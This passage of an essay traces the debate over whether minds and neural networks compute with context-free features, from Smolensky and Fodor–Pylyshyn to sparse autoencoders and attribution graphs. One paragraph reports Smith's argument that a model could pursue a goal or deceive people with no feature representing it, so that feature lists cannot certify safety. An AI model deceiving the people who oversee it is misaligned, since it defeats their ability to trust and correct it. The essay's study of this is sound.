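| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The container has the value 1 in both patterns, so subtraction removes it. The remainder is brown liquid in the shape of the inside of a cup, which represents coffee in a cup rather than coffee in general. Starting from a can with coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different remainder. The can might leave dry powder touching tin. Smolensky says that the various coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and that what they share, such as the burnt odour, plays roughly the role of the token COFFEE in a symbolic program. The program puts COFFEE in context by placing other symbols around it, whereas in Smolensky's networks the context changes the coffee pattern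 itself.

The division into coffee and cup is also only approximate. The feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to neither alone, much as "both switches are up" belongs to neither switch on the staircase. But each unit in the table stands for the same property in every pattern, so the example shows how a context-dependent concept can consist of context-free features. Smolensky adds that realistic units would stand for finer features.

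### Rules as approximations

Smolensky compares symbolic rules to classical mechanics, which is accurate enough under many conditions although quantum mechanics describes the underlying processes. His example is a network he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change when a resistance increases. Its connections act as soft constraints. Each favours certain combinations of values, but the others can override it.

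Given unlimited time and a consistent, complete problem, the network always gives the answer that Ohm's law requires. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, and if time is short, it makes more mistakes. The network shows how exact rules can describe a system that doesn't contain them, but it isn't evidence about people, because its designers built in its knowledge.

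Smolensky thinks that people follow rules consciously when they lack experience. They remember a rule as a sentence and carry it out step by step. With practice, the connections in their network produce the response before they can recall the rule. This is close to the Dreyfus brothers' account of how a novice becomes an expert, except that for Smolensky the expert's response still depends on features.

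### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that networks of this kind can't explain how people think. They compare a native speaker with someone who has memorized a phrase book. The second person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say the same of thinkers. Their argument runs as follows:

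1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements.
3. This explanation works only if each part makes approximately the same contribution to both thoughts.
4. If a network has such parts, and its processes respond to them, it implements a language of thought. If it doesn't, it leaves systematicity unexplained.
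5. So networks can at most explain how the brain implements a language of thought.

A language of thought is a system of mental representations that combine as words do in sentences, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out that the hypothesis that minds have such a system doesn't require every mental symbol to be complex, or every mental faculty to use complex symbols. The hypothesis could be true of reasoning even if catching a ball works differently.

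Some critics denied the first premise, which *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the premise to animals. They doubt that any animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They offer this as a bet rather than an experimental result.

The third premise conflicts with Smolensky's view of coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a family resemblance between meanings is not enough for reasoning. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something different in each sentence, nothing guarantees the conclusion, even if both meanings are transitive, meaning that each allows this kind of inference on its own. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are both transitive, but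 nothing about the relative speeds of turtles and Ferraris follows from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that idioms are exceptions, since knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket". But they think that in many other cases context only seems to change a word's meaning. On their account, "good" always means something like "answers to the relevant interest in", so a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed. One can even understand "a good flurg" without knowing what a flurg is. This keeps the meaning of "good" constant, but a listener still has to work out which interest is relevant, so part of the difficulty becomes part of the relevance problem.

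### Binding names to roles

If a network represents a thought by adding the patterns for John and Mary, the sum is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. One remedy is to have separate units for "John as agent" (the one who loves) and "John as patient" (the one who is loved). Fodor and Pylyshyn object that the first unit is no more closely related to the second than to a unit for "has a handle". Nothing then explains why a mind that can represent John as agent can also represent him as patient, and vice versa.

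Smolensky's answer is to represent people and roles separately and multiply them. The tensor product of two lists of numbers, written ⊗, contains every product of a number from one list and a number from the other. Suppose the patterns are:

John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1), agent = (1, 1), patient = (1, −1)

Leaving out the verb, the network represents "John loves Mary" in three steps:

1. Bind John to agent: John ⊗ agent = (1, 1, 2, 2).
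2. Bind Mary to patient: Mary ⊗ patient = (3, −3, 1, −1).
3. Add the results: (4, −2, 3, 1).

For "Mary loves John", the same method gives (4, 2, 3, −1), so the network can distinguish the two thoughts.

We find the agent by splitting the total into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplying each pair by the agent pattern, and adding. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. The agent pattern multiplied by itself gives 1 + 1 = 2, so we halve the results to get (1, 2), which is John. The patient pattern instead gives 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2, which we halve to get (3, 1), which is Mary.

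This method recovers the agent exactly because the patterns for the two roles don't overlap. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose the patient pattern is instead (1.4, 0.2), which overlaps heavily with the agent pattern. The total for "John loves Mary" is then (5.2, 1.6, 3.4, 2.2), and the same method gives (3.4, 2.8) for the agent. This is John's pattern plus 0.8 times Mary's, and it is closer to Mary's than to John's, so a network that chose the nearest match would wrongly pick Mary as the agent.

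Different weights can remove this interference. Multiplying each pair by (−1/6, 7/6) cancels the patient and gives exactly (1, 2) again. But if a third role points in another direction, no pair of weights can pick out one role and cancel the other two. The role patterns must then be longer, or the network will make some errors. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, meaning that a fixed network can represent structures of any size, but less and less accurately once they exceed its capacity.

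The tensor product method explains how a network can represent both thoughts about John and Mary with the same materials. But in this example, John is the same vector, (1, 2), in both roles, so the method doesn't need the context-dependence of the coffee example. This makes it closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's third premise than Smolensky's general view of constituents is.

### Are the parts really there?

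Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin (1991) object in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, that the parts of a tensor product have no causal role of their own. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page, and a machine can respond to it. When a network has the activity (4, −2, 3, 1), neither John's pattern nor the product of John and agent is present. Only the four numbers exist, and only they can cause anything. One could also split the same numbers in other ways, since 4 is 2 + 2 as well as 1 + 3.

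One reply is that a part can have its own effect without having its own location. Two people talking at once produce a single air pressure at a microphone at each moment, yet a suitable filter can respond to one voice and not the other. Similarly, a unit with the right weights will respond to the agent and ignore the patient, so its activity changes if we replace John but not if we replace Mary. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that complex representations need reliable processes for combining and recovering their parts, but don't have to contain those parts the way written sentences contain words.

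If a network first recovers John, Fodor and McLaughlin could say that it is merely implementing a symbolic process. But networks don't always have to recover the words first. In 1990, David Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences into distributed patterns and another to turn the patterns for active sentences directly into patterns for passive ones. The second network also succeeded with sentences outside its training set. The sentences were very simple, but the result shows that a process can depend on a sentence's structure without first extracting its parts.

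Fodor and McLaughlin also object that systematicity must follow from the theory as a matter of law. An engineer could build a tensor product network that binds John to both roles, but could equally build one that binds him only to agent. If this analysis is correct, Hadley doubts that any other existing network would do better.

However, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write a grammar in which JOHN may be a subject but never an object. To explain systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical type, and that this type can occur on either side of "loves". Smolensky likewise has to assume that any person can be bound to any role, so both theories show how a mind could be systematic without explaining why minds are systematic.

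By the mid-1990s the two sides still disagreed. *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major defender of the symbolic view had conceded in print that networks offered a different explanation of systematicity. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had replied that structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement, since many researchers were already trying to build it into networks. The charge of "mere implementation" remained. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarizes it as a dilemma in which networks either associate unstructured items, and so explain little of cognition, or only implement structured thinking, and so add nothing new to psychology. The second half is too strong. A network with overlapping roles is likely to confuse John with Mary when it has too much to represent, and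 a theory stated only in terms of symbols doesn't predict this.

### Learning to combine

If neither theory guarantees systematicity, training might produce it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this by giving people and a network the same made-up language. Some words stood for coloured circles. "Dax" was red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Other words were operations:

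- "Fep" repeats a colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates two colours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new instructions. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word into a single circle, as if it named a colour and not an operation.

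The network was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules. In every episode, it received some examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the answer. Because word meanings changed between episodes, the network had to infer them from the examples. Lake and Baroni call this meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn new words. Its connection strengths were fixed during the test.

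In the most successful training run, the network got every test instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on longer answers. It also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is weak evidence that it works as people do, because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training, in about the proportions they had observed in people.

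They also used two public tests of compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, a network translates commands into actions. It might see "jump" only on its own, for example, and then have to carry out "jump around right twice". COGS requires it to translate sentences into logical formulas. These were the error rates for the same type of network with and without meta-learning:

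| Test | Standard training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

These results give both sides some support. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that design alone doesn't make this kind of network systematic, since with standard training it nearly always failed to use "jump" in new commands. But they were wrong if they thought that only built-in symbols could make it systematic, because Lake and Baroni did so without adding any. The network may have learned to represent words and roles in something like Smolensky's way, but we can't tell from its scores alone.

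The network's learning was also limited, since it failed every time on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the combinations are new. They accept that children don't learn from thousands of artificial grammars, though children may improve with practice in a similar way.

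*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a related result with combinations of colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network handled combinations missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind came in blocks than when they were mixed together.

Large language models have had mixed results. Lake and Baroni's preliminary experiments with GPT-4 suggested that systematicity was still a problem, or at least an open question. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues reported that a language model could solve at least 99% of SCAN's longer commands after 14 examples. They prompted the model to break each command into shorter ones and solve those in order, so the researchers supplied part of the skill being tested. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could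 name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could usually infer the relation in one direction when the prompt stated it in the other, so this was a gap in recall, although it resembles a gap in a phrase book. These models are now old, so the results don't show how well current ones combine familiar parts.

### The case for a language of thought

In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue that evidence for a language of thought now comes from several fields. They describe six properties that such a system typically has:

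1. It has discrete parts.
2. A part stays the same whatever role it fills.
3. It applies predicates to things, as "is red" applies to a ball.
4. It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
5. Its representations can serve in many kinds of inference.
6. Its concepts are abstract, and not tied to one sense.

They claim that the six properties tend to occur together, even where there is no spoken language or conscious reasoning, but not that all thinking has this form. In perception, people who briefly see several objects may remember one object's colour but forget its orientation, which suggests that memory stores the two separately. Infants provide evidence about logic. In 2018, Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants two objects with identical tops, then hid both and scooped one into a cup so that only its top was visible. When the infants saw which object had stayed behind,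 they could work out which was in the cup. Even 12-month-olds looked longer if the cup then turned out to contain the wrong object.

The infant result shows that some reasoning by elimination doesn't depend on speech. But this reasoning may not require symbols for "or" and "not", since an infant could track two possible situations and drop one when it no longer fits. The memory result supports separate features, but not all six properties, since a network could also store colour and orientation in separate patterns.

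Some commentaries published with the article raise similar doubts. Ned Block replied that the evidence about objects concerns working memory, and that perception is more like a picture than a sentence. Jean-Rémy Hochmann doubted that infants have discrete representations of abstract relations. By contrast, Alon Hafri, E. J. Green and Chaz Firestone offered further evidence that vision combines discrete parts.

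Chalmers distinguishes two hypotheses that are both called the "language of thought". The first is that mental representations have a sentence-like structure, and the second is that thinking is computation over symbols. He accepts the first but rejects the second, and says that the article supports only the first. His distinction fits Smolensky's networks well. The pattern (4, −2, 3, 1) has the structure of "John loves Mary", but the network operates on the four numbers, none of which is a symbol for John or Mary.

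### How much can the parts change?

Fodor and Pylyshyn require only "approximately" the same contribution from a part in each context, and the example with John and Mary shows how much variation that can allow. Their patterns, (1, 2) and (3, 1), are about 2.24 apart. If a context shifts John's pattern by less than half this distance, about 1.12, it remains closer to John's original pattern than to Mary's, and a network that chooses the nearest match will still identify him. The margin shrinks as more people's patterns are added to the same space, and grows if the patterns have more units in which to differ.

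Parts can undergo larger changes and still combine if the changes follow a general rule. "Good" contributes something different to "good book" and "good rest", but someone who knows the rule can apply it to new nouns. Only changes that are both large and irregular threaten systematicity. If "loves" changed unpredictably whenever John and Mary swapped places, understanding "John loves Mary" would not help someone understand "Mary loves John".

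Reasoning requires more stable meanings than understanding does, because small changes can add up over a chain of steps, but the meanings don't always have to be identical. Suppose context can change the speeds that "slower than" compares by up to 10%. The inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris still holds, because the gaps in speed are enormous, but a similar inference about three cars with nearly the same top speed might fail. This gives a notion of similarity of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn said was missing, though only for relations that depend on a quantity. It also fits Smolensky's view that exact rules are approximations that hold under favourable conditions.

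Prototypes can vary more than this without harming systematicity. People expect large spoons to be wooden, but they have no trouble understanding "large metal spoon". They need something fairly stable to recognize the same concept in "large spoon" and "large metal spoon", but it may be much less than everything they associate with spoons. The pet fish problem is therefore not an objection to context effects in general.

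Systematicity therefore limits how far Dreyfus's view extends. If no element of thought kept any of its meaning from one situation to another, it would be a coincidence that people who can think about John loving Mary can also think about Mary loving John. But this limit applies only to systematic abilities, and many skills are not systematic. A tennis player with an excellent forehand, for example, may have a poor backhand. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect similar gaps in someone who had learned a language from a phrase book, so their argument gives no reason to think that skilled coping consists of parts that combine.

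## Do trained neural networks compute with features?

Hinton's 1986 network had to learn two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", it had to produce the right relative. Hinton did not supply features such as nationality or generation, but some of the hidden units, which lie between the inputs and outputs, came to roughly match them.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought Hinton's network was weaker evidence for features than it looked. Even the units that matched a feature also responded to other features, and most of the hidden units had no meaning anyone could state. Hinton had also picked a domain that people construct out of such features. In calculations with his model, the network learned the relationships from some sets of random starting connections without any obvious use of everyday features.

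The brothers conceded that we can always describe a simple layered network in terms of features of some kind. Each unit just above the inputs responds to a set of input patterns, so we can invent a name for that set and say the unit detects it. Units in the next layer detect combinations of these sets, and so on. The brothers called these "highly abstract features" and argued that such features don't amount to a theory of the domain, because teaching the network one more example would change what some of the units detect.

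The score for flats shows how this could happen. Suppose a unit is active when 2a + b − 3r is greater than 0, where a stands for a balcony, b for a lift and r for a busy road. The unit responds to flats on quiet streets that have a balcony, a lift or both, which is easy to describe. If further training changes the last weight from −3 to −2.9, a flat on a busy road with both a balcony and a lift scores 0.1, so it activates the unit too. The unit now detects flats that have at least one of the two amenities on a quiet street or both on a busy road, a category for which there is no word.

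The brothers were right that if every possible network can be described in terms of features, such a description is no evidence that a particular network uses them. (The next section discusses a proof that, without restrictions, one can fit any algorithm to a network.) Their point about further training is less convincing. Only one of the eight possible flats changed sides in this example, so the old description is still nearly right. Finding out how much a unit's role usually changes with training requires measurements, and the brothers gave none.

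### Directions instead of units

Many researchers now think that single units are the wrong place to look. Suppose a layer has two units, u1 and u2, and represents two features, f1 and f2, like this:

u1 = 0.6·f1 + 0.8·f2

u2 = 0.8·f1 − 0.6·f2

Each unit varies with both features, as the Dreyfuses observed in Hinton's network. But the weighted sum 0.6·u1 + 0.8·u2 equals f1, whatever the value of f2. If we plot the two units' activity, f1 is the distance along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A feature can therefore be context-free even if every unit that carries it responds to a mixture of features, as many neurons in the prefrontal cortex do.

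The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Its weak form is that networks represent many features this way, and its strong form is that they represent everything this way. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), researchers had usually combined two claims, that every representation lies along a single line and that a network's state is a sum of a few such representations.

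There is good evidence for the weak form. Researchers have found directions for the latitude and longitude of places, the truth of statements, the contents of squares on a game board, and AlphaZero's chess concepts. More examples like these can't establish the strong form, because researchers find them by looking for directions and would miss anything a network represents in another way.

A network with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that networks solve this problem by superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions, in directions that partly overlap. The activations x are then a sum

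x = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + f3·v3 + …

where each v is a direction of length 1 and each f is the strength of a feature. There are far more terms than dimensions, but nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment.

The simplest example fits three features into a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we multiply the activations by its direction, entry by entry, and add the results. Two directions at 120 degrees give −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half:

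| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer ignores negative readings, it can identify one or two active features, although with two, each reading is half as strong. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the network can't distinguish this from no active features. The next layer can also miss a weak feature. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the reading of feature 2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the next layer ignores.

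In a larger network, with a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, instead of a half. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps partly cancel and typically disturb a reading by about 0.16. With 1,000 others, the disturbance is about 0.49, which is enough to make a strong feature look weak or an absent one look present. So superposition works well only if few features are active at a time. Superposition also weakens the claim that features are independent, because although each feature makes its own fixed contribution to the activations, how accurately the rest of the network can read it depends on what else is active.

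### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It computes

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·z + c

where x is the original activations and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one of the learned directions, and the matching number in z is how strongly that direction is active. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and each direction is an entry. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

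|x − x̂|² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active entries. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k strongest entries.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 dictionary entries, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024, they trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One entry responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it would never lie.

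This hope depends on the dictionary containing the network's own features. But training rewards short descriptions, and the shortest description may not be the one the network uses. In the example with three directions, features 1 and 2 together put the activations at the point exactly opposite direction 3. A dictionary with only the three original directions needs two entries to describe this point, but adding the opposite direction reduces that to one. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by learning an entry for "1 and 2", even if the network never treats them as a unit.

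*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes make six features, and describing a blue square takes two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, so that describing a blue square takes only one. These combined entries resemble the conjunction we added to explain the staircase light, but that conjunction was necessary to get the right answer, while these only shorten the description by one entry.

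Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three entries in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. A related problem is absorption. If a dictionary has one entry for words that start with L and another for "lion", the autoencoder can activate one entry instead of two by building "starts with L" into the "lion" direction. The general entry then stays inactive whenever the word is "lion", so the label "starts with L" fits it for most words but has exceptions that are hard to predict. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that absorption was more common in dictionaries that were larger or allowed fewer active entries, so increasing the size does not solve the problem.

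Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find anything like Leibniz's alphabet of thoughts, a unique and complete set of indivisible units. They compared two dictionaries for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 768 and 1,536 entries. In the larger dictionary, 657 entries had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them responds to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was much worse at reconstructing the activations where that entry was active. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

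To test whether entries can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a larger dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. Overall, the parts it found explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not fully make up the entries. But the result does show that many entries aren't simple. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of a dictionary to suit the task, much as the removal man, the joiner and the chemist each divide a chair in the way that suits their work.

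### Different dictionaries for the same network

The entries also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if a single entry in the other dictionary matched both its reading weights and its direction to within about 46 degrees. By this fairly generous standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Even after nine training runs on the small model, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary appeared in no other. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an entry that makes sense to people may still be an accident of training.

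Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a pattern in this disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most entries reappeared either nearly every time (the stable entries) or almost never (the unstable ones). Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number roughly made up for the unstable entries being active less often. The unstable entries mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

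Although the unstable entries differed from one dictionary to the next, together they covered much the same region of the space of activations, much as two surveyors might map the same field with grids at different angles. This suggests that the autoencoders find something real in the network even where their entries differ. But it doesn't restore the idea of a single list of elements, because nothing in those regions favours one set of directions over another. The high average may also be partly due to the small model, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger models and larger dictionaries.

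Even a somewhat arbitrary dictionary could be useful, but the results here were also disappointing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained directly on labelled examples. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent advantage over simpler methods, though it noted that autoencoders might help with other tasks.

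Critics of features should be careful about citing these results, because a successful linear probe reads a direction and so supports the weak linear representation hypothesis. The method that failed was meant to find useful directions without labeled examples. A probe for harmful requests is trained on people's judgments about which requests are harmful, so its success shows that the network carries information about this distinction, but not that the distinction is one of the network's basic elements.

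### Days of the week

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its dimensions divides it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. The position of a city is reducible if its latitude and longitude vary independently. A list of dog breeds is reducible because two breeds never occur together in one dog.

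A circle is harder to divide into independent coordinates. Suppose we place the seven days evenly around a circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second can have only two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent.

Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary entries together and found circles of this kind for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday:

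| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the task, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can use it to calculate. In the other two models, the researchers moved the activations to the position on the circle calculated for a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those for the other day. The circle therefore carries the information about the day that the rest of the network uses.

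Finding that a network represents the days of the week on a circle doesn't establish how it adds two days to Monday. It might rotate the circle, but in 2026 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-ten addition. Both findings could be correct if the network reads the day from the circle and then does the arithmetic elsewhere.

A circle also suggests a continuous quantity, with Monday evening somewhere between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this, since "very early" and "very late" moved the activations slightly towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activations of three models around the circle in small, equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the later activations and the models' predictions changed little near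 each day and quickly in between, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states.

They also looked for something that the gaps might represent:

- Time of day. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the time moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved them about as much. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by about a minute at most, but an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours.
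- Uncertainty. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved from one of the days towards the centre of the circle, not towards the other day.
- Ordinary text. In excerpts from the web, the activations for each day were widely scattered. But most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days in roughly the same way. Once the researchers had subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

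Days of the week are separate things, so perhaps it is unsurprising that the network represents them separately, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour. They also found that some of the step-like pattern came from the model's predictions of the names of days, and they are cautious about treating the pattern as evidence for separate states. Still, the study illustrates why it helps to distinguish the claims about elements. The weekday states appear to be discrete, although they don't lie on separate, independent lines. Their positions depend on context, but their arrangement stays mostly the same across contexts, as with the odour patterns that drifted while keeping their order.

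### Meaning as use

Lewis Smith, the first author of the 2025 DeepMind report, argued in 2024 that his colleagues assumed more about features than they had shown. He accepted superposition and the weak linear representation hypothesis but doubted the strong form. He also doubted that features are monosemantic, meaning that each one has a single meaning that a person can state. These doubts are separate because a network could compute only with directions even if most of them meant nothing to us. For example, a counter in a program that repeats a step ten times has a definite job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so we can understand it only by understanding the program.

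Researchers usually label a dictionary entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Smith objected that this treats an entry's meaning as something it has by itself. Adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's, he proposed that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and said there is no reason to assume that its use is the same everywhere. In a small language model, he had found entries that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural in the sentences he was studying, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific.

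This is similar to Heidegger's point that nothing is a hammer apart from nails, boards and carpenters, but it is easier to test because researchers can change an entry and observe how the rest of the network responds. So Smith's argument counts against a way of labelling features, not against features themselves. It would count against features too if their uses turned out to vary so much that no description covered them.

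He also argued that a network may know things that none of its features represent. He relied on Dennett's criticism of the assumption that computation requires representation. In Dennett's well-known example, someone says that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description may help predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program stands for that policy, which results from how its many rules work together. The program represents the policy tacitly, as the old mechanical till represents the rate of sales tax.

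Some representation must be tacit, because a system that looks up a rule for moving a knight must still apply it. As with Minsky's frames, the regress has to end in a mechanism that works without looking up another rule. Smith argued that an animal can behave as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible without having any internal state that represents this goal. Similarly, a model might pursue a goal or deceive people although no entry in its dictionary stands for doing so, and reading through a list of its features would then not be enough to show that it was safe.

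A complete list of features might therefore not be a complete explanation, but the argument doesn't establish how much networks rely on tacit representation. Smith's example was AlphaZero, which might rank one move above another because of a search hundreds of moves deep, without representing any reason for the ranking. But that search takes place outside the network, and researchers have found information about later moves in the activations of Leela's network. So information that seems tacit may be represented explicitly in places researchers haven't yet examined.

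The strong hypothesis is also hard to test directly. If nobody can find a feature for some ability, the network may not have one, or it may have one that people don't recognize. A clearer test would be to find a mechanism that does a definite job but can't be described as operating on directions. The circles come close, but defenders have responded by allowing a feature to occupy several dimensions instead of one. This change is reasonable, but if defenders kept making such changes, the hypothesis would no longer rule anything out.

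In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he had been too cautious, and that the field had since moved away from the strong view. He now thought that versions of that view that included monosemanticity had always failed because they led to an infinite regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asked, how does the feature understand the concept? This is a good objection to the claim that finding the feature explains the understanding. But a defender can answer that a feature doesn't need to understand anything, because it gets its meaning from what activates it and what it affects. This reply is close to Smith's own view that meaning is use. He still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring a network, but not for finding its true variables.

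### Changing a feature to test it

The main evidence for features comes from experiments, such as those with the bridge and the circle of days, in which researchers change a feature and correctly predict what the network will do. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes another, in which a single dictionary entry for anger steered the text of a GPT-2 model better than a direction earlier researchers had built for that purpose. The results for weddings were more mixed. Such experiments answer part of the Dreyfuses' complaint about highly abstract features, because a researcher who merely invents a name for whatever a unit responds to can't predict from that name alone what will happen when someone changes the unit's activity.

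In 2025, Anthropic researchers used the same approach to follow a computation through several steps. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable network built from sparse features, and drew attribution graphs, which show how active features affect each other and the answer. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore worked as an intermediate step that the researchers could swap for another of the same type, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect of the parts of a thought.

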